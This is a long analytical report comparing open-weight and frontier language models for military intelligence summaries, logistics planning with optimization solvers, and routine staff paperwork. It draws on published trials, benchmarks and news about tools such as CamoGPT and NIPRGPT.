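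If a model keeps a hedge half the time, and a unit summarizes in two rounds, only about a quarter of the hedges will survive. Du and colleagues compiled a list of 91 phrases that show how certain a doctor is, and an intelligence staff could compile a similar list from its own standard wording. A simple program could then flag any summary sentence that lacks a hedge found in its source. The program would make mistakes, since reviewers found that Du and colleagues' own software extracted phrases correctly only 82 per cent of the time, but an analyst could dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds.

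### Trials with soldiers and analysts

The best military trial is an experiment at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, described in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 29 soldiers 50 news articles about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria and 30 minutes to answer questions about the attack. Fourteen soldiers, chosen at random, had deepCOM's AI search, automatic summaries and highlighted names. The other 15 had keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Seven experienced analysts did the same task without a time limit, and their answers served as the benchmark.

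The soldiers with AI scored over six and a half points higher, a statistically significant difference, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. The advantage came from short factual questions, and the groups didn't differ significantly on questions that required an argument. The AI search also got two trick questions wrong because it returned something from the articles when the right answer was "none" or "nothing".

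The study by Nitzl and colleagues is good evidence that the AI tool they tested helps under time pressure, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the summaries. The soldiers liked the summaries best of the tool's three functions, rating them 4.2 out of 5, and believed that the tool could speed up analysis, but these are users' impressions. The researchers suggest that AI may save time because the experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes. However, the experts had no deadline, while a timer stopped the soldiers after half an hour, so the times aren't comparable.

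In a 2024 civilian trial at ASIC, Australia's securities regulator, five assessors graded summaries by staff and by a model without being told which was which. According to Futurism, the model did worse on every criterion and couldn't give page numbers for its claims. Three assessors said afterwards that they had suspected some of the work was AI-generated, so the test wasn't entirely blind.

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, participants preferred summaries that people and a model had written together in 77 per cent of cases, and those by people alone in 11 per cent. In *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025), two finance professionals reviewed 20 summaries each from GPT-4o and a local model. They preferred GPT-4o's style for reports and thought the local model might be adequate for internal analysis,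 but found that both models' summaries needed manual correction. With only two reviewers, this is weak evidence of how the models compare.

Other military evidence is thinner. Johansson and Riihonen read Copilot's summaries to judge them but didn't score them. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, describes how users can question uploaded documents with CamoGPT and calls the tool "an experiment only", but gives no figures for quality or time saved. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit praises models for quick overviews of long documents. But it asks how anyone could verify that these overviews meet US intelligence agencies' standards for objectivity and traceable sources.

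### When a near-frontier model is good enough

A near-frontier model is good enough to write a routine digest with links to its sources. For example, a staff section might get a page each morning that summarizes 40 foreign news articles, and its officers open the ones that matter to them. If a summary omits a detail, officers can open the original article, and another article may well include the detail. In Liu and colleagues' test, open models were about one point less faithful than closed ones, a difference that an officer skimming 40 short items would hardly notice.

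Neither open nor closed models are good enough when somebody will act on a summary without reading the source. Small error rates add up over several facts, as they do over the steps of a long task. If a decision depends on three facts, a model that includes each correctly 95 per cent of the time will omit or misstate at least one in 14 per cent of its summaries, compared with 3 per cent for a model that does so 99 per cent of the time. Future models might improve that much, and a state that gave up frontier training would lose the benefit.

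It could get part of the benefit with existing models and some staff time. Liu and colleagues had each model check its draft against the source and revise it. After the revision, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the human summary for faithfulness fell from 68 to 64 per cent. An officer can also check the few statements that a decision depends on by following their links, which takes minutes and would catch the error about the river crossing.

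Checking the links in a summary doesn't reveal what it left out, and no one can read 300 pages for a commander who has 20 minutes to decide. The commander must then use the model's summary or go without one, so a model that handles long files better would be worth having. *DocScope* suggests that the best closed models already handle them better.

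## Logistics planning

Logistics staff look up facts in supply and maintenance manuals, draft requests and estimates, and work out which depot should send what to whom. A language model can do most of the looking up and drafting. A separate program has to calculate the shipping plan, using inputs that the model produces from a written description.

A mechanic might ask which oil filter fits a particular truck. The answer is in one passage of one manual, so retrieval works well and the model only has to repeat it. EdgeRunner's results on recalling doctrine suggest that a small open-weight model is enough for this. The most harmful error is probably a part number from an old edition, because nobody may notice until the wrong filter arrives two weeks later. Ordinary software can look up each part number in the current catalogue and show the mechanic the entry.

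An estimate also needs some arithmetic. Suppose 500 soldiers will spend four days in the field, and each needs 15 kilograms of food and water a day. The total is 500 × 4 × 15 = 30,000 kilograms, or 30 tonnes. The model has to find the number of soldiers in the order and the 15 kilograms in the planning tables, and a calculator can do the multiplication. If the model instead takes a figure from its training data, perhaps 10 kilograms from an article about peacetime exercises, the estimate will be too low but look just as credible. An officer can easily catch the error if the draft gives a source for each figure.

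### A plan for two depots

Suppose depot A holds 60 tonnes and depot B holds 40. The table shows what three units need and how much fuel, or how many hours on the road, it takes to move one tonne to each.

| | Unit 1 (needs 30 tonnes) | Unit 2 (needs 50 tonnes) | Unit 3 (needs 20 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From depot A | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| From depot B | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Let x(A1) be the number of tonnes that go from depot A to unit 1, and so on. The task is to minimise the total cost:

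2x(A1) + 4x(A2) + 5x(A3) + 3x(B1) + x(B2) + 7x(B3)

No quantity can be negative, and the plan has to respect these limits:

- Depot A: x(A1) + x(A2) + x(A3) ≤ 60
- Depot B: x(B1) + x(B2) + x(B3) ≤ 40
- Unit 1: x(A1) + x(B1) = 30
- Unit 2: x(A2) + x(B2) = 50
- Unit 3: x(A3) + x(B3) = 20

An optimization program, or solver, finds a plan and proves that no other plan costs less. Here, depot B sends all its 40 tonnes to unit 2, and depot A sends 30 tonnes to unit 1, 10 to unit 2 and 20 to unit 3, for a total cost of 240.

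If the order also includes a 25-tonne limit on the road from depot B to unit 2, that adds one line, x(B2) ≤ 25. Depot B now sends 25 tonnes to unit 2 and 15 to unit 1, while depot A sends 15, 25 and 20. The cost rises to 300. Each tonne that can't use the road adds 4, because depot B has to send it to unit 1 for 3 instead of to unit 2 for 1, and depot A has to send a tonne to unit 2 for 4 instead of to unit 1 for 2.

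If the language model leaves out the sentence about the road, the solver returns the first plan and reports it as optimal. That plan looks better than the correct one because it costs 60 less, but 15 tonnes get stuck at depot B, and unit 2 receives only 35 of the 50 tonnes it needs.

A language model can also try to work out the plan in text, without a solver. When Johansson and Riihonen asked Copilot about logistics, it suggested planning routes and optimizing supply chains. Asked what a language model could do there alone, it instead listed analysing text, answering questions and writing documents. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a solver helps in *OPT-Engine*. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, shipping problems of the same general kind as the depot example. It got every answer right at all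 three levels of difficulty when it wrote a program for a solver. Reasoning only in text, it got 10 per cent of the easiest problems right and none of the others, and every plan it proposed for the hardest ones broke at least one limit. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1 also got worse without a solver as problems grew, so a better language model doesn't remove the need for one.

### How often models write the right program

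The closest published test to military supply work is LogiOR, a set of 92 logistics word problems. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it and three broader sets to compare OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, its closed GPT-5, and their own OptiMind, a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote a program, received the solver's output and could revise the program four times. An answer counted as correct if the final cost or profit matched the reference answer. Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct on the first attempt, then the percentage correct after the revisions.

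| Problem set | gpt-oss-20b, open | OptiMind, open | GPT-5, closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiOR (logistics) | 55.2 / 66.3 | 63.9 / 68.0 | 59.8 / 66.3 |
| IndustryOR (mixed industrial problems) | 66.2 / 71.9 | 72.0 / 75.9 | 82.7 / 83.2 |
| Mamo-Complex (university exercises) | 65.0 / 86.8 | 85.4 / 89.6 | 87.9 / 89.4 |
| OptMATH (generated problems) | 66.7 / 81.5 | 75.7 / 82.9 | 81.8 / 89.9 |

On the logistics problems, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and the closed GPT-5 each solved about 61 of 92 after revision. The test was small, and GPT-5 was 11 points ahead on IndustryOR, so the tie may not hold for other supply problems. Both models failed on about a third of the logistics problems, which is far too many for a headquarters to trust their plans without checking them.

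Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and they argue for small models. In their main comparison, they gave OptiMind hints written by experts, such as a reminder that goods can pass through an intermediate depot, but gave GPT-5 none. When both models had the hints and all the revisions, GPT-5 led by 6.6 points on IndustryOR, and the two scored within about a point of each other on Mamo-Complex and OptMATH. The hints are still useful to an army because its logisticians could write similar ones about bridge limits or fuel convoys without training a model.

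Many older scores are unreliable because the reference answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues' experts had to correct or clarify between 41 and 51 per cent of the problems in the three broader sets. After the corrections, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 40–60 per cent to 70–90 per cent. The errors had lowered its scores, mostly by causing graders to reject correct answers, whereas *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, treats published scores as optimistic upper bounds because of such errors.

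The survey's best result on IndustryOR, 57 per cent, is therefore probably too low. Its best result is 97.3 per cent on simple textbook problems, but only 31.1 per cent on retail planning problems with several interacting constraints. People checked the reference answers for the retail problems by hand, so errors in them are unlikely to explain the low score. Wartime supply plans also have many interacting constraints, so the retail result matters more here than the higher scores.

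Small models can do much of this work if they can run and fix the programs they write. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of Alibaba's open Qwen models on 2,634 problems from nine sets.

| Model | One attempt | With solver feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.5 | 65.2 |
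| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.5 | 72.5 |

Feedback seems unable to make up for a model's weaknesses below some minimum size between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Above that size, a model that fits on a laptop scores within ten points of one nearly seven times as large. Luo and colleagues also had the models list the quantities, the goal and the limits before writing any code, and keep the list up to date. This added 2.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B but used 84 per cent more tokens, and it didn't help Qwen3.6-27B.

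Fine-tuning also helps small models. *OR-Toolformer* (2025) describes a small model trained to fill in requests to a ready-made solver service. It reports 40 per cent accuracy on MCF, a problem type not included in the model's training, compared with 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. MCF presumably stands for minimum-cost flow, the family that includes the depot example. An accuracy of 40 per cent is still far too low for planning, and the newer general models do much better on most test sets.

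### Forgotten limits and confusing tables

Chen and colleagues also looked for what makes DeepSeek-V3.2 fail. More complicated wording made little difference, and neither did adding a fixed amount to the total cost. But accuracy fell clearly when they added one or two simple limits, such as a closed road or a minimum stock on a certain day. The mathematics was no harder, but the models sometimes left the new limit out of the program. Zhang and colleagues also list missing capacity limits among gpt-oss-20b's recurring errors. The mistake in the depot example is therefore common, and it matters a lot in war, when an order is likely to include limits that the textbook problem lacks.

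Solver feedback is better at exposing extra limits than missing ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, seven warehouses hold 1,793 units in total and need 1,494. OptiMind first required each warehouse to end up with exactly what it needed, which left nowhere for the other 299 units. The solver reported that no plan was possible, and the model changed "exactly" to "at least". If the model leaves out a road limit, however, the solver can still return a plan without reporting an error, even though the plan may break that limit.

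The model can still catch the omission by comparing the finished plan with the order. In another of the paper's examples, a plan stored more goods than the warehouse could hold, and the model detected the error in the output and corrected the program. A simple script can help by listing every number in the order that doesn't appear in the solver's input, such as the 25 in the depot example. It would miss a limit stated only in words, such as a ban on fuel trucks crossing the old bridge, so an officer who knows the area should also read the list of limits before anyone loads a truck.

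These tests mostly give the model all the figures it needs in the text. A real supply staff keeps its figures in tables and has to work some of them out first, like the 30 tonnes for 500 soldiers. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote existing problems to include this step. The models got 23 per cent of answers exactly right when the text contained every figure and 22 per cent when the figures were in separate tables. This fell to 8 per cent when the models had to calculate some figures from other columns, and to 7 or 8 per cent when they had to forecast them from past values.

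Models often calculated a figure correctly and then failed to use it properly in the program, so the forecasts weren't the main problem. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, the correct value for a single missing figure, its partial-credit score rose only from 0.182 to 0.185. Unrelated extra columns did little harm, but columns with similar meanings lowered the partial-credit scores. A stock table with separate columns for items on hand, reserved, under repair and on order would present the same difficulty.

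The low percentages are weak evidence about the gap between open and closed models. The open models were old, and Liu and colleagues built the test partly from Mamo, the collection in which Zhang and colleagues found so many errors. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on the version that gave every figure in the text, although much weaker models did well on that version's easier problems. The test required programs in AMPL, a specialised modelling language, so unfamiliar syntax probably caused some of the failures. Among the models that could write AMPL, Claude Opus 4.6 was far ahead of Llama 3.3. Claude's partial-credit score on the university exercises fell from 0.85 to 0.61 when it had to calculate some of the figures, while Llama's fell from 0.19 to 0.15.

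### Military trials

Accounts of military pilot programmes are much less detailed than these tests. In *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, an article from the US Army's centre for lessons learned, Pharathikoune (2025) claims that CamoGPT can plan convoy routes, save fuel and help predict equipment failures. The article does not name the base model or report any tests or results, and it tells users to have an expert check every answer.

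If CamoGPT does not use a solver, its convoy routes need especially careful checking. Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on finding the shortest round trip through several towns, which resembles a supply run to several outposts. When the model worked in text alone, its accuracy fell from 58 per cent on the easiest trips to 2 per cent on the hardest, compared with 80 per cent on the hardest when it used a solver.

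US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which moves American forces and supplies around the world, used AI when Spain closed its airspace in March 2026 and more than a dozen American tanker aircraft left bases there. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Stars and Stripes (2026) that his staff very quickly asked their AI tools how much capacity they would have if they moved tankers elsewhere. General Randall Reed, who leads the command, told DefenseScoop (2026) that AI gets his staff to solutions sooner and with better information. Neither official named a base model or gave a measured result, so although their statements are good evidence that the staff find the tools fast, they only weakly support the claim that the resulting plans are better.

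Another TRANSCOM project shows that a military can automate shipping plans using an optimization engine, rather than a language model, for the calculation. Amazon adapted the engine from the one it uses for its own air freight. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, lists route planning, yearly and quarterly scheduling, and handling disruptions among its functions. TRANSCOM is also working on tools for moving casualties. According to DefenseScoop, the laboratory developing them applies language models to patient movement and also has a routing tool.

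Other parts of the American supply system are at an earlier stage. Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* reports that the Army's III Armored Corps will use and refine Gallatin's Navigator platform in exercises and planning over 18 months. Those exercises could produce the missing evidence if the Army publishes the results. In *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration*, Swank (2026) describes the director pressing staff at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the American forces, to make faster use of predictive data. This is still a goal, and there are no results to judge yet.

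The Chinese military systems that Haver catalogued were for intelligence, so they don't show how well the PLA could plan supplies with a language model. But Chinese civilian research covers logistics planning thoroughly. Luo and colleagues work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and at Huawei, and *OPT-Engine*'s lead author works for Cardinal Operations, a Shanghai company. A PLA supply staff could today use a solver with the open Qwen and DeepSeek models tested in these papers, though we can't tell from the papers whether any does.

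### The model, the records and the links

Wrong stock records can ruin a plan as badly as a faulty program can. Suppose depot A has issued 15 tonnes that nobody has entered in the system, so it holds 45 tonnes instead of the recorded 60. The 300-cost plan calls for sending out all 60, so some unit goes short by 15 tonnes, the same shortfall as when the model left out the road. Even a perfect model would produce this error, because nothing in its input indicates that the record is wrong.

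Missing links between systems have a similar effect. The engineers may have measured the road and recorded the 25-tonne limit in a database that the supply staff can't search. The language model is then never given the sentence it was supposed to include.

Invented rates can show how these problems combine. Suppose a plan depends on 20 stock records, each 98 per cent likely to be right, and the model writes a correct program 70 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the program and all the records are right in only 47 per cent of plans. A model that is correct 95 per cent of the time would raise that to 63 per cent, and so would keeping the old model and improving the records to 99.5 per cent. Not every wrong record spoils a plan, but a large plan may depend on far more than 20 records.

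American projects suggest that data and the connections between systems are a serious limit in practice. Federal News Network (2026) describes a tool called JDST, meant to gather logistics data scattered across many Pentagon systems before AI looks for shortages and suggests remedies. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* notes that TRANSCOM and its surface transport command keep a lot of data in old systems. Neither source measures how many plans fail for lack of data, so it is plausible but unproven that data matters more than the model. If it does, a state that gave up frontier training could still get most of the available improvement by cleaning its records and connecting its databases.

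Routine resupply also requires less of the language model than the tests do. If a depot serves the same units every day, an analyst can write the basic program once, test it for a month and then change only the stock levels, needs and road limits. AMPL supports this by keeping the program and the data in separate files. The language model then only has to read the day's messages and propose changes, such as lowering one road's limit to 25 tonnes, which an officer can approve in seconds.

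A better model would be most valuable when the problem is new and time is short. After an ally closes its airspace, the old routes may be useless, and the staff may have no tested program for the new situation. They need a model that can turn several pages of orders into a correct program that includes every limit, and do it within the hour. Current open models can't do that reliably, and GPT-5 did no better on LogiOR. But GPT-5's lead on IndustryOR suggests that stronger models make fewer mistakes on some unfamiliar problems, so further frontier training could be militarily valuable.

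## Routine staff paperwork

Besides plans and intelligence, a headquarters produces the same paperwork as any large office. Officers write yearly evaluations of their subordinates, citations for medals, memoranda, meeting notes and slides. Contracting staff describe the work a company must do, and almost everyone has to look up rules on leave, travel or pay.

By 2024, American forces were using language models for much of this. *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024), issued by the U.S. Marine Corps that October, told its members about two tools they could use on official computers. It suggested the Army's CamoGPT for awards, report summaries, and weekly situation reports drafted from a list of points, and the Air Force's NIPRGPT for complicated emails, policy documents and computer code. It also warned that both could be entirely wrong and made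 users responsible for checking their output. NAVFAC, the Navy's construction command, has since trained staff to use such tools for letters and for performance work statements, which set out what a contractor must deliver.

### Why most mistakes are cheap

Suppose a captain asks a model to draft a medal citation for a sergeant who cut her unit's repair backlog from 31 vehicles to 9, and the draft says 19 instead of 9. The captain knows her work, so he can correct the number in seconds. If he misses it, the error won't affect any troop movements, and the sergeant will probably notice it and the office will print another certificate.

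The same reasoning applies to short computer programs. TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches* reports a 2024 talk by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. She said a language model had been particularly successful at helping her staff write code, because errors were easy to catch and did little harm.

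Mistakes in some paperwork are harder to fix. A soldier who trusts a wrong answer about leave may lose leave days, and a contract that omits a repair deadline may cause trouble for years. CENTCOM also uses a model to help staff decide which documents they may disclose, and nobody can take back a secret after its release. In these cases, someone has to check the model's answer against the regulation, contract or document before acting on it.

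Accurate meeting notes can still be unhelpful. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, CENTCOM's staff had to summarize many more meetings, for readers as far away as the National Security Council in Washington. They tried generating the summaries automatically from audio recordings, but Moore said this didn't help because the recipients had different ideas of what was important. A stronger model would have the same problem unless someone specified what each recipient wanted. CENTCOM had more success using a model to direct readers to the relevant part of a document.

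### CamoGPT

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center started work on CamoGPT in autumn 2023 and released it in spring 2024, according to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*. Aidan Doyle, one of its engineers, told her that his team hosted published models from companies like Meta, Google and Mistral and didn't train any. The team had about eight people, five of them contractors.

In early 2025, CamoGPT ran on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials* reports that Eric Schmitz, a manager at the center, called the model "expendable" if a better one came out. He cared more about whether soldiers used the software built around it.

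Reported user numbers for CamoGPT differ because they come from different dates and count different things. The latest is from DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026).

| Date | Reported users | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 10,000 | People using the tool, over no stated period | TechTarget |
| Early 2025 | About 4,000 | People using it daily | WIRED |
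| August 2025 | 75,000 | "Users", with no definition | Comanse |
| January 2026 | Thousands | People using it daily | DefenseScoop |

The first two figures are compatible if 10,000 people used CamoGPT at least occasionally and 4,000 of them, or of a somewhat larger group, used it on a typical day. The 75,000 figure probably counts everyone with an account. Neither it nor the vague "thousands" from January 2026 shows whether daily use grew as fast.

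CamoGPT runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and on SIPRNet, which carries secret material. Open-weight models still work on classified networks, where staff can't reach the open internet. Moore compared working on such a network to working in "a barren wasteland" because of that restriction.

Doyle wanted an Army-specific model that would recognise more acronyms and base its advice on doctrine. TRACLM's results on Army exam questions give some reason to doubt that such a model would do much better, and a glossary might be enough for the acronyms.

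CamoGPT was the Army's main office assistant until the service launched the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace in 2025 and made CamoGPT a research tool again. The U.S. Army's announcement, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, which was generated with the new platform, lists closed models from OpenAI and Google alongside several open ones. Ask Sage supplies the platform under a contract worth up to $49 million, and each user needs a paid subscription after a 30-day trial.

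### NIPRGPT

The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT in June 2024 to help staff with correspondence, background papers and code. The laboratory described it as an interim tool that staff could practise with while commercial products went through security checks. According to a trade report that Nordot republished, the laboratory ran open-source models on its own computers at launch and didn't train them.

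Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* says that the Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT used later, but that they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which are closed. By December 2025, a spokesperson was describing NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools. The early months are therefore evidence about open-weight models, but some of the praise from 2025 may be for closed ones.

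About 80,000 people tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and over 700,000 across the Pentagon had used it by the end. Both totals are cumulative, so they include anyone who asked one question and never came back.

NIPRGPT's users were "just trying to get time back", said Collen Roller, who created the tool, mostly by having it outline presentations and summarize several meetings. The laboratory had worried that people would ask how to make something destructive. DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot* lists three main uses after five months: summarizing documents, drafting them and writing code. According to Air Force Times, an official told reporters in July 2024 that most users also connected the model to documents for their own jobs. This suggests they valued access to their own files at least as much as the model's general knowledge.

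The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing concerns about cybersecurity and control of data. In December, an Air Force memo set 31 December as NIPRGPT's closing date and told users to move to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for commercial models. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that users had three weeks to move and no tool for exporting their work. The closure went ahead, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, published afterwards, describes it in the past tense.

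### How much time the tools save

The published accounts of CamoGPT and NIPRGPT give no controlled measurement of time saved or quality. The closest evidence is a small test at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. In *Large Language Model (LLM) Comparison Research*, Fisher, Wagner and Garrison (2024) analysed data on New York holiday rentals and US defence spending, first by hand and then with GPT-4, OpenAI's closed model of 2023. They estimated that GPT-4 saved 105 to 130 minutes, or around 60 per cent of the time.

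That estimate is probably too high for ordinary work. The researchers already knew the data before they used GPT-4, and they judged the results themselves. GPT-4 also made mistakes that took some expertise to notice. It filled in missing review dates with zeros and left location out of a model of rental prices. When the researchers asked for maps of defence spending in the first and last years, it drew the same year twice.

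Fisher and colleagues also had GPT-4 write executive summaries of three of the institute's papers, and each summary took about 30 seconds. One paper described a method for forecasting how many airmen would leave the Air National Guard, and GPT-4 left out its main result, a 70 per cent improvement over a simpler forecast. Another named seven factors that slow down software purchases, including the software's architecture and the testing strategy. GPT-4 wrote instead about rigid procurement, outdated rules and resistance to change, which one would expect to find in almost any paper on the subject. Fisher and colleagues thought this summary covered the material much as the published one did, which seems generous.

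GPT-4 is now far behind the best open-weight models, so the test says little about how often a current model would make these errors.

Users' own estimates are much larger. In Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), staff at the Space Force's purchasing command describe using NIPRGPT to turn a strategic plan into entries for Jira, a program that tracks tasks. They say one person did in an hour or two what had taken two or three people a full week. But they also say that when they had NIPRGPT write code to load the entries into Jira automatically, fixing the code sometimes cancelled out the time saved.

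Jacob Glassman, a senior technical adviser, demonstrated the Navy's DoN GPT by asking it for an acquisition strategy, the document that explains how the Navy will buy something. DefenseScoop's *Inside the Navy’s strategic pursuit to prototype and deploy genAI at scale* reports that he chose sharks with laser beams on their heads, a joke from an Austin Powers film, and had a draft in five minutes, with some misspellings. This shows that the tool could reproduce the format of the Navy's past strategies, but a request for a fictional product can't show whether the strategy was any good.

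To get better evidence, the Navy asked staff in March 2026 to record the time AI saves them, starting with how long each job takes without it, according to ExecutiveGov. It also launched a contest for the largest savings, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*. The baselines should make the savings easier to measure, but the contest winners won't be typical users. In SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy*, a member of a purchasing team says AI lets it work as if it were 30 per cent larger. If so, each purchase takes about 23 per cent less of the team's time. That is a far smaller saving than doing a week's work in an hour, and more believable as an average over a whole job.

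Where defence data are missing, researchers have used civilian results. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, estimates a potential efficiency gain of up to 17 per cent across military and civilian functions. It applies efficiency gains from civilian work such as call centres, programming and mid-level writing to the working hours of comparable military jobs. The estimate therefore holds only if military staff spend their hours in similar ways.

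### Reports that nobody reads

Drafting a document faster has little value if the document isn't useful. Congress required about 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). The article quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, on using a model to draft a report in five hours instead of spending 200 hours of staff time on it.

If a model saved 195 hours on each of 1,400 reports, it would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time employees. The Pentagon has more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Even by Michael's figures, the saving is negligible for the department as a whole, though it matters a good deal to a short-staffed office.

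Some of that saving might disappear. When a report takes a week to write, people have a reason to ask whether anyone needs it. If it takes an afternoon, Congress or a general may ask for more reports, and the recipients may have their own models summarize them. Dropping an unnecessary report saves all 200 hours without using a model.

### Evaluations, awards and personal data

Evaluations matter more than most paperwork because promotion boards use them to choose between people they have never met. If every officer asks the same model to improve the wording, the evaluations may all describe the sergeant as a "dedicated leader who consistently exceeds expectations", which would not help a board member with 300 files choose between them.

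Military awards and evaluations used standard phrases before language models existed. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, recalls that his first award for changing posts arrived two years late and was plainly another officer's award with his name put in. A model could make boards fairer, since a good sergeant would no longer suffer for having an officer who writes badly. The useful part of an evaluation is what the person did, such as cutting a backlog from 31 vehicles to 9, and the officer has to supply that whichever model writes the text.

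Burke's stronger point is about counselling, the regular talks in which leaders tell subordinates how they are doing. He thinks some soldiers would rather have no feedback than feedback from a machine, even if it is correct, because they would take it as a sign that their leader couldn't be bothered. He offers no measurements to support this opinion. Still, better prose from a model wouldn't answer the objection, and a soldier might well object more to a moving letter from a model than to a clumsy one.

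Models can read evaluations as well as write them. DefenseScoop reports on VECTOR, an Army application that uses the rules for writing evaluations and past promotion-board data to show soldiers how they compare with their peers. If officers learn which phrases such a tool rates highly, they will have their models use those phrases.

Language models may save almost no time on awards. On a forum for military aviators, one user, Brett327, reports using tools like ChatGPT and Gemini, but another, SteveHolt!!!, writes his own awards. He says most have eight lines, three and a half of them identical every time, and he thinks checking a model's draft would take longer than writing the rest. These are anonymous anecdotes, but his reasoning applies to any text that short.

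A more practical problem is that evaluations contain personal data. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) banned users from entering personally identifiable information, health records and anything else that US privacy law protects. The Navy has a similar rule for GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov. An officer who pastes in a whole evaluation form therefore breaks the rule. The officer can replace the name with "Sergeant X", but a detail such as her being the unit's only Korean-speaking medic still identifies her.

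Even when the model runs locally, colleagues or administrators may be able to read these details, because the software may store every conversation. The Air Force logged NIPRGPT sessions and reserved the right to inspect them. It also warned users that many harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. A more capable model wouldn't change these risks, which depend on access rules and on where the computers are.

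Another objection is that writing teaches people to think. The U.S. Army's *GPT*, an opinion article on the service's website, argues that chatbots make soldiers lazier and less critical. It cites a civilian study in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google or with no tool while researchers recorded their brain activity. That is weak evidence about staff officers, who may save their effort for more important work than memos. The worry is more serious for lieutenants who have not yet learned to write orders. A better model would probably make the problem worse, because its users would have fewer mistakes to catch.

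### Reviewing documents in bulk

In early 2025, after President Trump ordered the Pentagon to eliminate diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility policies, the Army's Training and Doctrine Command used CamoGPT to search its policies, programmes and publications for references to those subjects. Doyle wouldn't discuss the details, but he told WIRED he would do such a job by putting the documents into a collection and asking questions about them. He saw the tool's competitor as "control+F", the keyboard shortcut for finding a word.

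Unlike a keyword search, even a fairly weak language model can tell equity in hiring from home equity in a mortgage guide. But retrieval finds only some of the relevant passages, so for a complete review the model has to read every passage.

A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP to process the 80 million tokens of Army publications that TRAC collected, using the same arithmetic as for sorting posts. That takes around eight hours on one data-centre chip and costs about $40 at a rental price of $5 an hour.

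People still have to read whatever the search flags. In the Pentagon's wider purge of online content, officials marked 26,000 images for removal, including pictures of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, presumably because of its name (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*, 2025). The department also took down and then restored pages about well-known veterans such as the baseball player Jackie Robinson (MPR News, *The Pentagon's DEI purge*, 2025). Neither report connects these errors with CamoGPT, but the errors show that mistakes in a bulk review become serious when staff delete material before anyone has looked at it.

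An army can use the same method to find manuals that still mention a retired vehicle, or two regulations that contradict each other. It can also screen its own publications for ideas its government dislikes. Such screening used to be limited by how much people could read. Restrictions on frontier training would not bring that limit back, since models from 2024 can already do the reading.

### What a stronger model would add

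Suppose an officer takes 60 minutes to write a memo without a model. With one, the officer spends 5 minutes on instructions and 10 on checking, plus 20 on repairs if the draft is bad. If the model writes a bad draft one time in five, the memo takes 19 minutes on average (5 + 10 + 0.2 × 20). If it does so one time in twenty, the memo takes 16. These figures are invented, but they show why the first usable model brings most of the benefit. The weaker model saves 41 minutes and the stronger one saves only 3 more, because the officer has to give instructions and check the draft either way.

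NIPRGPT and CamoGPT fit this fairly well. Many people used them when the models were much weaker than today's open ones. Amanda Bullock, who led AI work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, hoped in 2024 that commercial tools would "vastly surpass" NIPRGPT, and said that enthusiastic users kept asking for better features. But she also said the laboratory lacked enough computing power. More chips and better connections to programs like Jira would have helped those users without any new frontier model.

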